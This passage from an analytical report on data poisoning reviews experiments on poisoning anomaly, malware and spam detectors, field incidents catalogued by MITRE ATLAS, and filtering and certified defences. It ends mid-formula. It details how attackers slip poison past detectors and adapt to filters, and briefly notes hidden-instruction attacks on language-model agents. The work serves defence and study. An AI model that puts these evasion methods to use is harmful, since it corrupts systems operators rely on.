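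PCA models the directions in which data vary most. An attacker who controls one site can send fluctuating extra traffic along a route so that, after retraining, the detector treats large changes on that route as normal. The attacker then floods the route to disable a service. The detector missed 4% of such floods when trained on clean data. One week of poisoning that added an average of 4% to the traffic on the route's links doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume by 5% from week to week over three weeks, the chance of escaping detection was 50%. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) later evaluated poisoning of this kind of detector and developed a defence in *Antidote*.

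The three-week result does not isolate the benefit of going slowly, because the attacker may also have added more traffic than in the one-week attack. If the weekly increases compound, traffic in the third week was about 16% above normal. Adding 10% more traffic is also different from poisoning 10% of the data, because the attacker sent the extra traffic throughout the training week and could affect most of that week's measurements of the route.

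The attack is close to clean-label poisoning because the traffic was real and the network measured it correctly. The detector's only error was treating all of the traffic as ordinary use.

### A water plant that was harder to fool

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about industrial plants. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Like the anomaly detector in *PACE*, it flagged data with a large reconstruction error as unusual. The attacker controlled one or more sensors, reported false readings, and knew the detector's parameters and training schedule. An outsider would know much less, and the poison was not clean-label because the readings were false.

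The operator retrained only on data that raised no alert, so the attacker had to move in small steps. The attacker also needed the retrained detector to accept the final attack without raising false alarms on clean data, because false alarms might have led the operator to investigate.

Kravchik and Shabtai first tried artificial wave signals that ranged from −1 to 1. In one arrangement, poisoning could hide changes of up to 0.4, but this took more poisoned sequences than the training set had clean ones. The amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the change and was larger for larger training sets. When the detector examined short overlapping stretches of the signal, as plant detectors usually do, the attacker could not make it accept any significant reading above the normal peak.

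They then used recordings from a small water treatment plant in Singapore. Ten recorded attacks falsified sensor readings, for instance by reporting a low water level until a tank overflowed. Most pushed a reading far outside the sensor's normal range, and poisoning could not hide any of the ten at full size. It hid four after Kravchik and Shabtai made them smaller. Attack sizes in the table are multiples of the sensor's normal range.

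| False reading | Original size | Largest size hidden | Poisoned sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level falls by 1 mm a second | 0.893 | 0.551 | 2 |
| Level below the low mark | 0.769 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Level above the high mark | 0.582 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Level below the danger mark | 1.213 | 0.41 | 1 |

The attack that used no poisoned sequences was small enough to go undetected without them, and lowering the alert threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. The test conditions also made the attacker's task easier, because the clean training data were only ten times as long as the attack. When the operator retrained on a random mixture of old and new data instead of adding the new data to the old, the attacker needed more poison, but the overall findings were the same.

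### Why the two detectors reacted differently

A likely reason for the disagreement is that a false reading from one of the plant's sensors can contradict readings from the others. If one sensor reports a falling water level while another shows water flowing in, the autoencoder can detect the contradiction because it has learned how the two readings normally relate. Extra traffic on a network raises the measurements on every link it crosses, so they remain consistent. The attackers' knowledge cannot explain the disagreement, since the attacker who knew more did worse.

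The detectors differ too. An attacker can influence PCA simply by adding variation. Madani and Vlajic's *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* describes PCA as extremely sensitive. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that their autoencoder had too few parameters to learn to accept the attack without changing its response to normal data.

The network's attacker also had only to raise the share of floods that went unnoticed, whereas the plant's attacker had to hide one particular large change completely. In the one-week attack, the network's detector trained on the poisoned week, while the plant's detector trained on old clean data as well as poisoned data.

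Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the results do not show which matters most. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* examines questions beyond the 2020 result, including whether poison transfers between plant detectors and how well attacks work when the plant actively counters them.

In this respect, the university's cluster is more like the network than the plant. Users choose both the features of their jobs and what the jobs do, so a poisoned job's running time is consistent with its features, and there is no second sensor to check them against.

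### Drift that a monitor does not notice

Operators might detect gradual poisoning by monitoring the model's errors. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested how well such monitoring detects slow changes, using four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a world model that predicted its next sensor readings, and a detector raised an alert when the prediction errors became unusual. After 300 normal steps in a 1,000-step run, Hong began shifting the robot's velocity readings. The shifts were not chosen to mislead a particular model, so this was not an attack. The experiment measured only whether the drift was detected, not how the drift would affect retraining.

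When the shift grew steadily, the detectors went from almost never catching it to almost always catching it within a narrow range of drift rates. All three types of detector had such a threshold, but its value varied. For one type, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the settings. Hong could predict the threshold well from the detector's settings for most of the robots, but the predictions did not carry over from one robot to another. An operator would therefore have to measure the threshold on their own system. Larger world models made more accurate predictions but did not lower the threshold, because the detector measured errors relative to their normal variation.

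Even a noticeable drift can do damage before a detector detects it. At a drift rate of 0.05, a one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data to raise an alert. This robot was unstable, though, and fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift.

No detector flagged a shift that rose and fell in a regular wave, even at the greatest strength tested. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative shifts cancelling out, so that errors never accumulate. But at a strength of 0.01, the steady drift reached 7 after 700 steps, while the wave never exceeded 0.01. Even the strongest wave peaked at 0.5, which a steady drift of only about 0.0007 per step would reach by the end of the run. The small size of the shifts, rather than their regular rise and fall, may therefore explain some of the missed detections.

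### When more poison worked less well

The operator of the water plant left unusual data out of retraining. Malware analysts may instead include it, since an unusual file could be a new kind of malware that the classifier needs to learn. Yang, Lie and Papernot studied such a system in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026). A classifier sorts files into malicious and harmless, and a drift detector ranks them by how much they differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the highest-ranked files, 500 of them in most tests. The most unusual files also enter the next training set, with correct labels.

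The attacker could not see either model but knew 10% of the original training files and used them to build surrogates. The poison for the retrained target consisted of harmless files that contained a trigger and were correctly labelled as harmless. For the backdoor to work, a malicious file containing the trigger had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the top 500.

More poison generally helps the attacker against a classifier alone, but Yang and colleagues found that it could lower the success rate when the classifier was combined with a drift detector called CADE. They found this with both collections of software they tested, and saw similar effects with a second detector, Transcendent, built on the same kind of autoencoder.

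This happens because the autoencoder compresses each file into a short list of numbers from which it must be able to reconstruct the file. When many poisoned files crowd into the region for harmless software, the autoencoder has to spread them out to distinguish them. Files with the trigger then end up far from the centre of that region, so the detector ranks them as unusual and sends them to the analysts. The effect was especially strong on the collection with more files and features, where poison from surrogates of the autoencoder also did much worse than poison from surrogates of the classifier.

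The experiment covered one retraining round, and every sample added in that round was poisoned. In practice, honest files would take some of the places in the training set and dilute the poison. The results show that adding more poison can backfire, but not what would happen over a year of updates.

### Cases that nobody examines

The ranking in a system like this also determines which mistakes the analysts can correct. If it places a malicious file low on the list, nobody inspects the file, and the system never receives the label that would show the ranking was wrong. The cluster's scheduler avoids this problem as long as every job eventually runs and is timed. In systems that allocate inspections or investigations, the cases ranked low may never be examined.

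*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this problem for software that decides where to send police. Officers discover crimes only where they go, and the software uses those discoveries to decide where to send them next. In the model, the chance that police visit an area is proportional to the number of crimes recorded there.

The same model can describe an insurer with one investigator and two queues of claims, A and B, where 10% of the claims in each queue are fraudulent. The investigator examines one claim a day, and the system starts with five recorded frauds in each queue. An attacker then submits five fraudulent claims to queue A, and the insurer correctly records all five. Queue A now has 10 of the 15 recorded frauds, so the system sends the investigator there two thirds of the time. Because the true fraud rates are equal, about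 two thirds of the newly discovered frauds also come from queue A.

On average, queue A's share stays at two thirds forever. A ends up with most of the visits in about 91% of runs, compared with 50% without the attack. If the investigator had visited both queues equally, the five extra records would have left A with only about 50.5% of the total after 500 more discoveries. Keeping all the data therefore does not dilute a burst that also determines where new data come from.

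Ensign and colleagues prove that a small real difference has an even more extreme effect in the long run. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends every visit to the second queue. The chance that the next recorded fraud comes from B is

$$\frac{0.11\, n_B}{0.10\, n_A + 0.11\, n_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of records so far. If B has 60% of the records, it supplies 62.3% of new ones, and if it has 90%, it supplies 90.8%. Its share therefore tends to keep rising.

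With such similar rates, though, B's share rises extremely slowly. Starting from 50 records in each queue, B would typically need about 150,000 discoveries in total to reach a two-thirds share. Over any realistic period, chance and the early records would matter more than the one-point difference. The early records are also the ones an attacker could influence most easily.

Larger differences between areas have a faster effect. Ensign and colleagues simulated policing in two areas using data from Oakland. The true crime rates justified sending 56.7% of the police to the first area. The simulation gradually discarded old records, much as a sliding window does. Over 1,000 simulated days, the system moved towards sending all the police to the first area.

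Labels that do not depend on visits reduce the problem. In policing, residents provide these labels by reporting crimes. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and people report crimes at the true rates, the area with the 10% rate ends up with 46.4% of the visits instead of the correct 47.6%. Reports remove nearly all of the error in this case, but they introduce a new error if residents report a smaller share of crimes in one area than in the other.

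Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some discoveries from places that get many visits. When A gets two thirds of the investigator's visits, the insurer would keep one third of the frauds found there and two thirds of those found in B. New records would then come equally from both queues, and the effect of an attacker's burst would fade as discoveries from other people's claims accumulated. In simulations without an attacker, this correction brought the shares close to the true rates. It would not stop an attacker who kept submitting fraudulent claims to A, because it does not distinguish those claims from anyone else's.

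Their model has no attacker, and the experiments on anomaly detectors and malware do not test whether missing labels can preserve the effect of poison over many rounds. Zheng and colleagues observed a related effect in a poisoned index advisor, which converged on mediocre indexes and stopped trying better ones.

*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) comes closer to testing it. The attacked systems repeatedly choose one of several options and learn the result only for the option they chose. The attacker could not see the system's parameters or rewards, and regularly retrained a surrogate model to keep up with the system. The paper proves that the total harm grows at least in proportion to the number of attacked rounds. However, the attacker alters the information the system receives before each choice, so this is not clean-label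 poisoning. Each altered input can also cause a bad choice immediately, so the total would grow in this way even if the system recovered as soon as the attack stopped.

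## Evidence from deployed systems

The operator of a deployed system can rarely identify the poisoned samples or retrain the model without them to measure the harm, as a researcher can in an experiment. A public report of poisoning may therefore depend on one company's interpretation of its own logs.

### Tests against early spam filters

A Bayesian spam filter learns from past mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new message. Spammers respond by adding words common in legitimate mail. People call this "Bayesian poisoning" whether the added words only help the current message get through, which is evasion, or change how the filter treats later mail.

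In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the evidence, including two attacks he had presented in 2004. Both targeted POPFile, a spam filter he worked on. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he put a remote image in each message to see which ones had arrived, then trained a second filter on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam through. The second filter served as a surrogate, but the attack was evasion rather than poisoning, and blocking remote images was enough to stop it.

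Other tests did poison the training data, using correctly labeled messages. Graham-Cumming describes work at Dalhousie University in which researchers added common English words to spam. The messages were still spam, but the filter learned to treat the common words as signs of spam. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The researchers also added the words to the test messages, so these figures may reflect both poisoning and evasion.

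Graham-Cumming also tried to dilute the filter's evidence. A word that appears in 300 of 3,417 spam messages (8.8%) and 7 of 6,658 legitimate ones (0.11%) is strong evidence of spam. If the filter then learns from 341,700 more spam messages without that word, the word appears in only 0.09% of spam and becomes slight evidence that a message is legitimate.

He tested this on stored mail, using a filter that retrained itself on every message it classified. Each poisoned message had the header of a real spam message and one random eight-letter word as its text. With 341,700 of them, about 97% of all the mail in the test, the filter's detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. Each extra spam message delivered took roughly 3,400 poisoned messages. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

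In a 2008 laboratory test, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving particular emails. Both results show that a real filter could be attacked this way, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so outside the laboratory.

### Campaigns against Gmail

Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", according to Google's *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

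Google could see the reports arriving, so its account is good evidence that outsiders try to corrupt a system that learns from its users. But the account is first-party, and Bursztein does not say whether the attempts made the filter worse. The campaigns were also not clean-label poisoning, because the labels were false. Where users supply the labels, submitting false ones is easier than finding correctly labelled messages that harm the filter, so attackers probably have little reason to try the harder method.

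### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

The best-known field case that resembles clean-label poisoning comes from *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE still updates. The case involves VirusTotal, a platform where anyone can submit a suspicious file and see how antivirus products classify it. Security companies also use the submitted files as data.

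Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The samples had identical compile times, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that the sender had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce variants of one original file. Several security vendors began to classify the variants as members of the family, although most of them would not run.

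MITRE lists this as a real incident in which the variants poisoned the data that vendors' models learn from. However, it cites no published investigation and gives no measurement of any model before and after the incident. The sender is unknown. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also lists the case, but it credits McAfee and classes its entry as an ATLAS case study, so it does not confirm the case independently.

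The sender's purpose is also uncertain. Bursztein describes underground services that test malware against antivirus products until it goes undetected. Someone checking whether rewritten ransomware could escape detection might have left the same traces on VirusTotal without intending to affect any model.

The attack fits the meaning of "clean label" that Vassilev and colleagues use, because the attacker supplied the files and the vendors supplied the labels. But the labels may not have been correct, since a file that cannot run is unable to lock anything, so an honest analyst might not call it ransomware.

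### A raised exploit score

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit a known software vulnerability within the next 30 days. Security teams use the scores to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's third version, which uses 1,477 features. Outsiders can easily influence some of them, such as the number of Twitter posts that mention a vulnerability and whether code for exploiting it is on GitHub. The labels come from a separate source, networks of intrusion detectors and decoy computers that record attempted attacks.

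In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024), a data scientist at the security vendor Morphisec, tested whether false signals could change a vulnerability's score. He chose a 2017 vulnerability with few mentions on Twitter and no exploit code on GitHub. He posted ChatGPT-written tweets about it and created a GitHub repository with "exploit" in its name that held only an empty file. The score rose from 0.10 to 0.14, which moved the vulnerability from the 41st to the 51st percentile.

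These scores are probably percentages, because a probability of 0.10 would be well above the 90th percentile. In the version that Jacobs and colleagues evaluated, only 7.3% of vulnerabilities had a probability of 0.088 or more. If the scores are percentages, the estimated chance of exploitation rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. That rise would have little practical effect. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which companies typically fixed about 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, so one near the middle of the ranking would still have to wait.

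The test covered a single vulnerability, with no untouched ones for comparison. Morphisec also sells a product that helps customers prioritise vulnerabilities. Ikar acknowledges that something else could have caused the change but considers this unlikely, because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier.

Even if the false signals did raise the score, this was not poisoning. They changed the model's inputs for one vulnerability, which can change the score without changing the model's parameters. If Ikar deleted the tweets and the repository, the score should fall again. The tweets would stop counting anyway, since the system counts them for at most 90 days.

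This would become poisoning only if the developers trained a new model on data that included the false signals, and that model scored other vulnerabilities differently as a result. The third version learned from one year of data, so the signals would have to appear within the training period.

The effect would then probably be the opposite. Suppose that 4,000 vulnerabilities have exploit code on GitHub, about the number Jacobs and colleagues found, and that attackers exploit 25% of them (1,000). Somebody then creates empty repositories for 4,000 other vulnerabilities that nobody exploits. The detectors correctly record no attacks on these, so the exploited share falls to 12.5%. A model trained on this data would probably give less weight to code on GitHub, and so give lower scores to some dangerous vulnerabilities.

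That would be clean-label poisoning, but one false repository would lower the share by less than 0.01 percentage points. A flexible model might also learn to recognise the false cases from other features, such as a vulnerability's age. Jacobs and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no evidence of attackers manipulating the system's inputs. They expected its many separate data sources to limit what attackers could achieve, although they did not filter out automated tweets.

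### Expired web domains

Some attackers may be able to reach training data without using the target system. Many very large image and text datasets are distributed as lists of web links, and anyone who trains on them downloads the items from the original sites. If a site's domain name has expired, an attacker can buy it and replace the content at the same address. A poisoned replacement image would count as clean-label if it still matched the original caption.

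In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that expired domains gave access to a small share of the data in web-scale training sets. According to MITRE, they showed that enough domains were for sale to poison ten popular datasets. The study is strong evidence that outsiders could access the data, but it does not show that anyone has harmed a deployed model this way.

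This attack remains possible wherever people download data from bare links, because domains keep expiring. Provenance controls can prevent it. For example, the publisher can supply a digital fingerprint of every original item, and the downloader can reject items that don't match. MITRE's July 2026 version still describes many of these datasets as vulnerable, but it relies on the original study and gives no newer count of domains for sale. A scheduler or database that learns only from its own log is not exposed to this attack.

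### Incident records up to July 2026

MITRE classifies the cases in its collection as incidents or as exercises, in which researchers attack a system to test it. The 21 most recent cases in the July 2026 version, all added that year, are 4 incidents and 17 exercises. None involves poisoned training data. Most concern assistants and agents built on language models, which attackers often manipulate through instructions hidden in text.

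One of the four incidents shows outsiders copying a model they could not see, though they aimed to reproduce its abilities rather than poison it. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on answers from its model Claude.

Researchers have also used surrogates in evasion attacks on live commercial systems. In 2019, a team at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to write messages that got past the original. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services and found inputs that caused errors in both the copies and the real services.

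MITRE's ratings show the same gap. It rates training-data poisoning as "realized", meaning that real attackers have used it, but rates surrogate models, which it calls proxy models, only as "demonstrated".

The attack in MITRE's catalogue that most clearly harmed a deployed system was much cruder. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan sent abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Tay began to write similar abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its launch. Tay learned from the messages themselves, without separate labels, so the distinction between correct and incorrect labels doesn't apply.

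A claim by Trend Micro, a security vendor, is harder to assess. The company says it submitted a case to MITRE based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a model hosted in a cloud container. It presents the case as part of a trend towards attacks on the infrastructure that supports AI. An attacker who had broken into that infrastructure would have much more power than an outsider who can only submit samples.

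None of these cases combines all four parts of the threat.

| Case | Attacker could not see the model | Correct labels | Surrogate | Harm after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPFile, 2004 | Yes | Not relevant to evasion | Yes | No |
| Gmail | Probably | No | None reported | Not reported |
| VirusTotal | Probably | Disputable | None reported | Not measured |
| EPSS | Yes, though its design is public | Unchanged | No | No retraining shown |
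| Expired domains | Yes | Possible | No | Not shown |
| Tay | Probably | No separate labels | None reported | Yes, though how Tay learned is unclear |

The AutoML test on image classifiers comes closer than any of them, but it was an experiment.

### What a lack of reports can show

Operators could easily miss an attack of this kind. On the university's cluster, they might notice only that honest users wait a little longer after a Sunday update, and a busy new department would be an obvious explanation. To confirm poisoning, they would have to suspect particular jobs, still have them in the log, and retrain the model without them. Even then, they would probably not discover a surrogate, because the attacker trains it on a computer the operators don't control.

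Suppose 50 such attacks have taken place, and each had a 1% chance of being noticed, correctly explained and made public. The chance of seeing no reports would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, so a lack of reports would barely help to distinguish 50 attacks from none. With 500 attacks, that chance would fall below 1%. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence against very frequent attacks than against occasional ones. The 1% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure.

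Surveys of companies also miss attacks that respondents did not recognise. Catalogues also depend on what people choose to submit, and security vendors have a commercial interest in publicising threats.

A lack of reports is equally consistent with these attacks being very rare. Attackers often have easier and faster options, such as filing false spam reports or disguising a single input.

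## How well defences work, in tests and in proofs

Operators can filter suspicious samples out of the training data or train the model so that a few samples have little influence on it. Researchers judge filters mainly by testing them against known attacks. For some training methods, they can also prove a limit on what a given amount of poisoning can change. Methods with such a proof are called certified defences.

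### Filtering by similarity

Checking labels cannot find clean-label poison, since the labels are correct, and inspecting the samples helps only slightly more. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels.

A filter can instead compare each sample's label with the labels of similar samples. Deep k-NN uses a network's internal features to find the $k$ training samples nearest to the one it is checking, and removes that sample if its label differs from the most common label among them. In feature collision, the poisoned dog image lies among cat images in feature space, so most of its neighbours are labelled "cat" and the filter removes it. The method assumes that the other samples' labels are correct, which is reasonable when the attacker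 cannot change labels.

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, compares samples with a few that an expert has already verified. In the main tests there were 22, made up of two clean photographs from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network turns each image $i$ into a list of features $z_i$, and SAGE estimates the probability that the image is poisoned as

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau \, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)} \, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau \, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)}}$$

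The sums run over the verified examples, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and sim is the cosine similarity. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. A larger $\tau$ gives the most similar examples more weight. Suppose $\tau$ is 13, and an image has one similarity to all 20 clean examples and another to both poisons. The poisons outweigh the clean examples if the second similarity is at least 0.18 higher than the first.

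Twenty-two examples are far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE does not train on them. Han and colleagues trained the network beforehand on CIFAR-100, a separate photo dataset, to predict each image's class by the same kind of weighted comparison.

The tests of SAGE and other filters used CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among the 50,000 training photographs and 20 poisoned datasets for each attack and strength. The table gives average results for gradient matching with pixel changes of up to 16 steps, when the operator trains the model from scratch. EPIC removes images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean.

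| Filter | Attack success (%) | Poisons found | Clean images lost | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0 | 0 | 94.9 |
| SAGE | 5 | 480 | 417 | 89.9 |
| Deep k-NN | 10 | 39 | 186 | 90.1 |
| Meta-Sift | 40 | 51 | 949 | 89.5 |
| EPIC | 5 | 60 | 20,115 | 87.9 |

SAGE was tested against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, each at three strengths. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons and discarded between about 270 and 510 clean images. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

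The results for Deep k-NN are puzzling because the attack's success fell from 95% to 10% even though the filter left more than 460 poisons in the data. Xu and colleagues had found that using a quarter less poison barely weakened gradient matching against photographs of dogs. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images. The filtered and unfiltered models may therefore have differed in some other way, such as their training settings. Such a difference could explain part of the drop in attack success for every filter, but it would not affect the counts of poisons found.

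SAGE did less well in harder tests. On TinyImageNet it found only 126 of 250 poisons and cut Bullseye Polytope's successes from six of 20 trials to two. It reduced the success rate of four clean-label backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. A filter called FLARE did better against all four, but it removed so much data that the model's accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

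The 22 verified examples may also take a lot of work to collect. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an inspector who never makes a mistake has to examine about 200 random images to find two poisons, and one who misses 86% of poisons has to examine about 1,400. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

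They did not test what happens if the expert mistakes a poison for a clean example. Other defences compare the data with a trusted reference set, often of 100 to 1,000 clean samples, and can be very sensitive to poisons mistakenly included in that set. According to research that Han and colleagues cite, five defences of this type failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned.

### Applying the filters to jobs and messages

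The same idea can work for running times, with a filter that compares each job's time with those of similar jobs. In the earlier example, 90 jobs took 10 minutes each, and an attacker submitted 10 that the scheduler could not distinguish from the rest but that took 200 minutes each. The filter would remove the attacker's ten jobs. It would also remove such jobs if they came from honest users, and the model would then never learn that the program sometimes runs for hours.

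Such a filter does nothing against a flood of unusual queries, because the queries most similar to a poisoned one are other poisoned ones, and all their row counts are consistent. SAGE might detect them if the operators had already confirmed a few as poison, but Han and colleagues tested it only on photographs and say that other kinds of data would need separate evaluation.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter on data closer to a scheduler's log. Its classifiers use up to 22 features to separate genuine safety messages between vehicles from falsified ones. The attacker overwrites some features of genuine messages with extreme values typical of falsified messages, but keeps the label "genuine". The defence scores each message on several signs, including its neighbours' labels and the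 number of near-identical messages. It then changes the most suspicious labels to "falsified" and removes some of the remaining messages. With this defence, attack success stayed low as the number of compromised vehicles grew, and ordinary accuracy changed little.

The test favours the defence, because overwriting many messages with the same values produces the near-identical copies that the defence looks for. An attacker could avoid this by varying the values. The poison also may not be clean-label, since a message with falsified features arguably deserves the label "falsified". On the cluster, a defence that replaced a measured running time with a guess would add wrong labels to a log that had none.

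### A firewall that learns from live traffic

Web application firewalls inspect requests to a website and block attacks. The system in *WAPP* (2026) learns from traffic which values each form field normally receives, such as letters and digits in a username, and blocks anything else. The poison is malicious requests that got past the existing defences, which the system then learns as legitimate. This works like a false label, so the poisoning is not strictly clean-label. However, the attacker needs only the access that any visitor to the site has, and the operators retrain on whatever arrives.

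With no trust filter active, the researchers trained rules for a username field on 990 legitimate requests plus varying amounts of poison, then sent ten attacks.

| Poisoned share of requests (%) | Number of poisoned requests | Attacks admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

*WAPP* classes the rules as degraded at 0.2% and broken at 0.5%. The poisoned rules blocked none of the 15 legitimate requests in the test, so a check on legitimate traffic would not have revealed the poisoning. Such small amounts of poison probably work because the unfiltered system accepts special characters it has seen only a few times. A few requests containing a quotation mark can then make the field accept every attack that needs one. A field for free-text comments admitted three of the ten attacks even without poison, because legitimate comments contain much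 of the same punctuation.

The trust filter uses up to seven signals. Some remove individual requests, such as those the older firewall flagged. Others prevent the system from making any rule for a page until at least 50 different network addresses have used it. The last one allows a special character in the finished rule only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it.

On a dataset of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, the full filter cut the share of attacks admitted from 35% to 9%. The share of rules that admitted at least one attack fell from 73% to 11%. *WAPP* combines these measures into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%. An older method that profiles request values scored 62%. Forty poisoned requests survived the removal step, so the restrictions on pages and characters provided much of the protection. Without the 90% rule, the score fell to 77%.

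That rule is also the main drawback, because it blocks legitimate input. With the filter on, no attacks got through the username field at poisoning rates up to 10%, but the filter blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. It also blocked all 15 legitimate comments in the comment field. For structured fields, it blocked only about 2% of legitimate requests in the larger test.

Lowering the requirement from 90% to 10% solved the problem for usernames. In another test, the field then accepted all 43 legitimate names and still blocked 13 real attacks. But the lower requirement also makes poisoning easier. In a separate experiment, an attacker spread requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours to satisfy the other signals, and got a chosen character into up to 50% of the observed values. That was too few to meet the 90% requirement but would have been enough to meet a 10% one.

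### Attackers who plan for the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that attackers can defeat data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious samples before training, by adapting to the filter. A filter's success against attacks not designed to evade it is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once attackers know about it.

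Attackers might adapt to a nearest-neighbour filter, for example, by submitting poisoned samples that are almost identical. If the filter checks five neighbours, six such samples are enough, because each one's nearest neighbours are the other five. All six labels agree, so the filter keeps them. Checking more neighbours makes this harder. On CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN checks 5,000, the number of photographs in each class, so 500 poisons can supply at most a tenth of the neighbours. But a program with only 30 honest jobs in the log does not have 5,000 neighbours to check, and an attacker's 40 similar jobs would outnumber the honest ones.

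Han and colleagues discuss but do not test attacks designed to get past SAGE. An attacker who cannot see the network or the verified examples cannot calculate the score SAGE will give a sample. However, SAGE relies on the poisons resembling one another. An attacker could vary them more without knowing anything about the filter, though each poison would probably then have less effect.

### Limiting each sample's influence

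Some training methods limit the influence of every sample, so operators do not have to identify the poisoned ones. A common technique is gradient clipping, which caps how far one sample can move the model's parameters in a single training step.

In the example with 90 jobs of 10 minutes and 10 of 200, the model's estimate $m$ settles where the jobs' pulls cancel out. With squared error, each job pulls in proportion to the difference between its time and $m$, and the estimate is the mean, 29 minutes. If the operators cap each pull at 30 minutes, the balance becomes

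$$90\,(10 - m) + 10 \times 30 = 0$$

and $m$ is about 13.3 minutes. The 10-minute jobs now stay ahead of other people's 20-minute jobs. But if the long jobs come from honest users and keep arriving, the right average is 29 minutes, and the clipped estimate is too low by almost 16.

Differential privacy goes further by adding randomness to training. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised training method $M$ is differentially private if

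$$P(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon} \, P(M(B) \in S) + \delta$$

for any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one sample and any set of outcomes $S$. Here $\epsilon$ measures how much one sample can change the probabilities, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure. Researchers developed the definition to keep a model from revealing personal data, but a limit on one person's influence is also a limit on an attacker's.

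The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds samples. If $\delta$ is zero, changing $n$ samples can multiply a probability by at most $e^{n\epsilon}$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and clean data lead to some harmful ordering of the queue 1% of the time. With 10 poisoned jobs, that probability is at most 2.7%. With 50, the bound is 148%, so it no longer limits the probability.

A small $\epsilon$ can make estimates much less accurate. Suppose the operators estimate a program's average time from 100 jobs, each limited to between 0 and 200 minutes. Replacing one job can change the average by up to 2 minutes. The standard method for reaching an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 adds random noise with an average size of 2 divided by 0.1, or 20 minutes, which would scramble the order of short jobs. With 10,000 jobs, the average size of the noise falls to 0.2 minutes.

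The loss of accuracy therefore falls mainly on rare kinds of job. This fits Sosnin and colleagues' warning, drawn from earlier research, that private training can have discriminatory effects. Operators can also train normally and add noise to each prediction, but this noise must allow for the worst possible dataset, so it is often larger than necessary.

### A guarantee based on time

Limits on the number of poisoned samples are of little use if an attacker can cheaply submit more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure an attack by time instead. Each sample has a timestamp $t$, and data collection ends at $t_{\text{end}}$. They define

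$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - \min t + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = \max t - \min t + 1$$

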